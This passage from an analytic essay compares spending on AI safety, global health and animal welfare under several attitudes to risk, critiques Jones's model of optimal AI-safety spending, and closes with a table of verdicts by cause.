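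These results don't depend on totalism. In the simpler model, population size cancels out, so one person would make the same choice as ten billion. Jones's model also maximises expected utility, so it includes no aversion to risk about welfare itself. Making utility more curved in consumption makes people more cautious about extinction because the alternative is extra consumption, which then adds less welfare for people who are already fairly well off. By contrast, applying a curve to the world's total welfare reduced grant A's lead over grant B.

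Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on safety. In the model, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1% if they spend nothing. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, gives no weight to future generations, and sets the curvature parameter to 2.

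Jones's solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in about a third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, far more than it spends now.

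These headline figures seem too high given Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and in his model it lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts ten years of reduced consumption as one. If the cost is multiplied by ten, a 1% risk no longer justifies any spending, and the risk has to exceed about 2.4% before it does. At a 10% risk, the best amount is again 15.8% of GDP.

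Whether safety spending is worthwhile at lower levels of risk depends mainly on how effective it is. Jones assumes that the first billion dollars reduces extinction risk by about a thousandth of a basis point. The estimates in Clatterbuck's talk range from 0.1 to 10 basis points, roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much. Even at 0.1 basis points, a billion dollars would save about 3,400 American lives in expectation, worth $34 billion at Jones's value of life. Each additional billion would presumably reduce the risk by less.

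Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on prevention, without appealing to longtermism, and that a democratic government couldn't base its policy on the longtermist argument because that argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. A government can therefore have a strong reason to fund AI safety even if a risk-averse totalist would be unsure whether to support it.

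### Verdicts by attitude and cause

In the table below, C marks verdicts based on a calculation and A marks verdicts based on argument alone. The calculations depend on assumed inputs, and those that use Duffy's model treat AI safety as a typical project to reduce existential risk.

| Attitude | AI safety | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Best if its effects last 10,000 years or more; similar to hen campaigns if they last centuries (C) | Behind both other causes (C) | Hen campaigns do about 60 times as much good as nets (C) |
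| Outcome risk aversion, if extinction is the worst outcome | Best if its effects last 10,000 years or more (C) | Behind both other causes (C) | Hen campaigns are best if the effects of safety work last only centuries (C) |
| Outcome risk aversion, if survival could be worse | Preventing extinction may be good or bad, depending on k and the chance of misery (C); making bad futures less likely is good (A) | A certain benefit keeps its full value (C) | More valuable if it makes lasting animal suffering less likely (A) |
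| Curved value | Ahead of a certain benefit in most cases, but by less than under expected value (C) | More competitive, because it helps even if humanity dies out early (C) | More competitive for the same reason (A) |
| Difference-making risk aversion | Worse than doing nothing if it could easily backfire (C) | Nets are good, but behind hen campaigns (C) | Hen campaigns are best (C) |
| Ambiguity aversion about how the world goes | More valuable if it removes a share of an unknown danger (C) | Little change (A) | More valuable if it helps most where suffering is greatest (A) |
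| Ambiguity aversion about whether the grant helps | Conservative projects remain good; risky ones can be worse than nothing (C) | Nets lose little value (C) | Hen campaigns lose little value; shrimp projects lose more (C) |
| Risk aversion about consumption | Large public spending is justified if the danger is high or the work is effective (C) | Not compared | Not compared |
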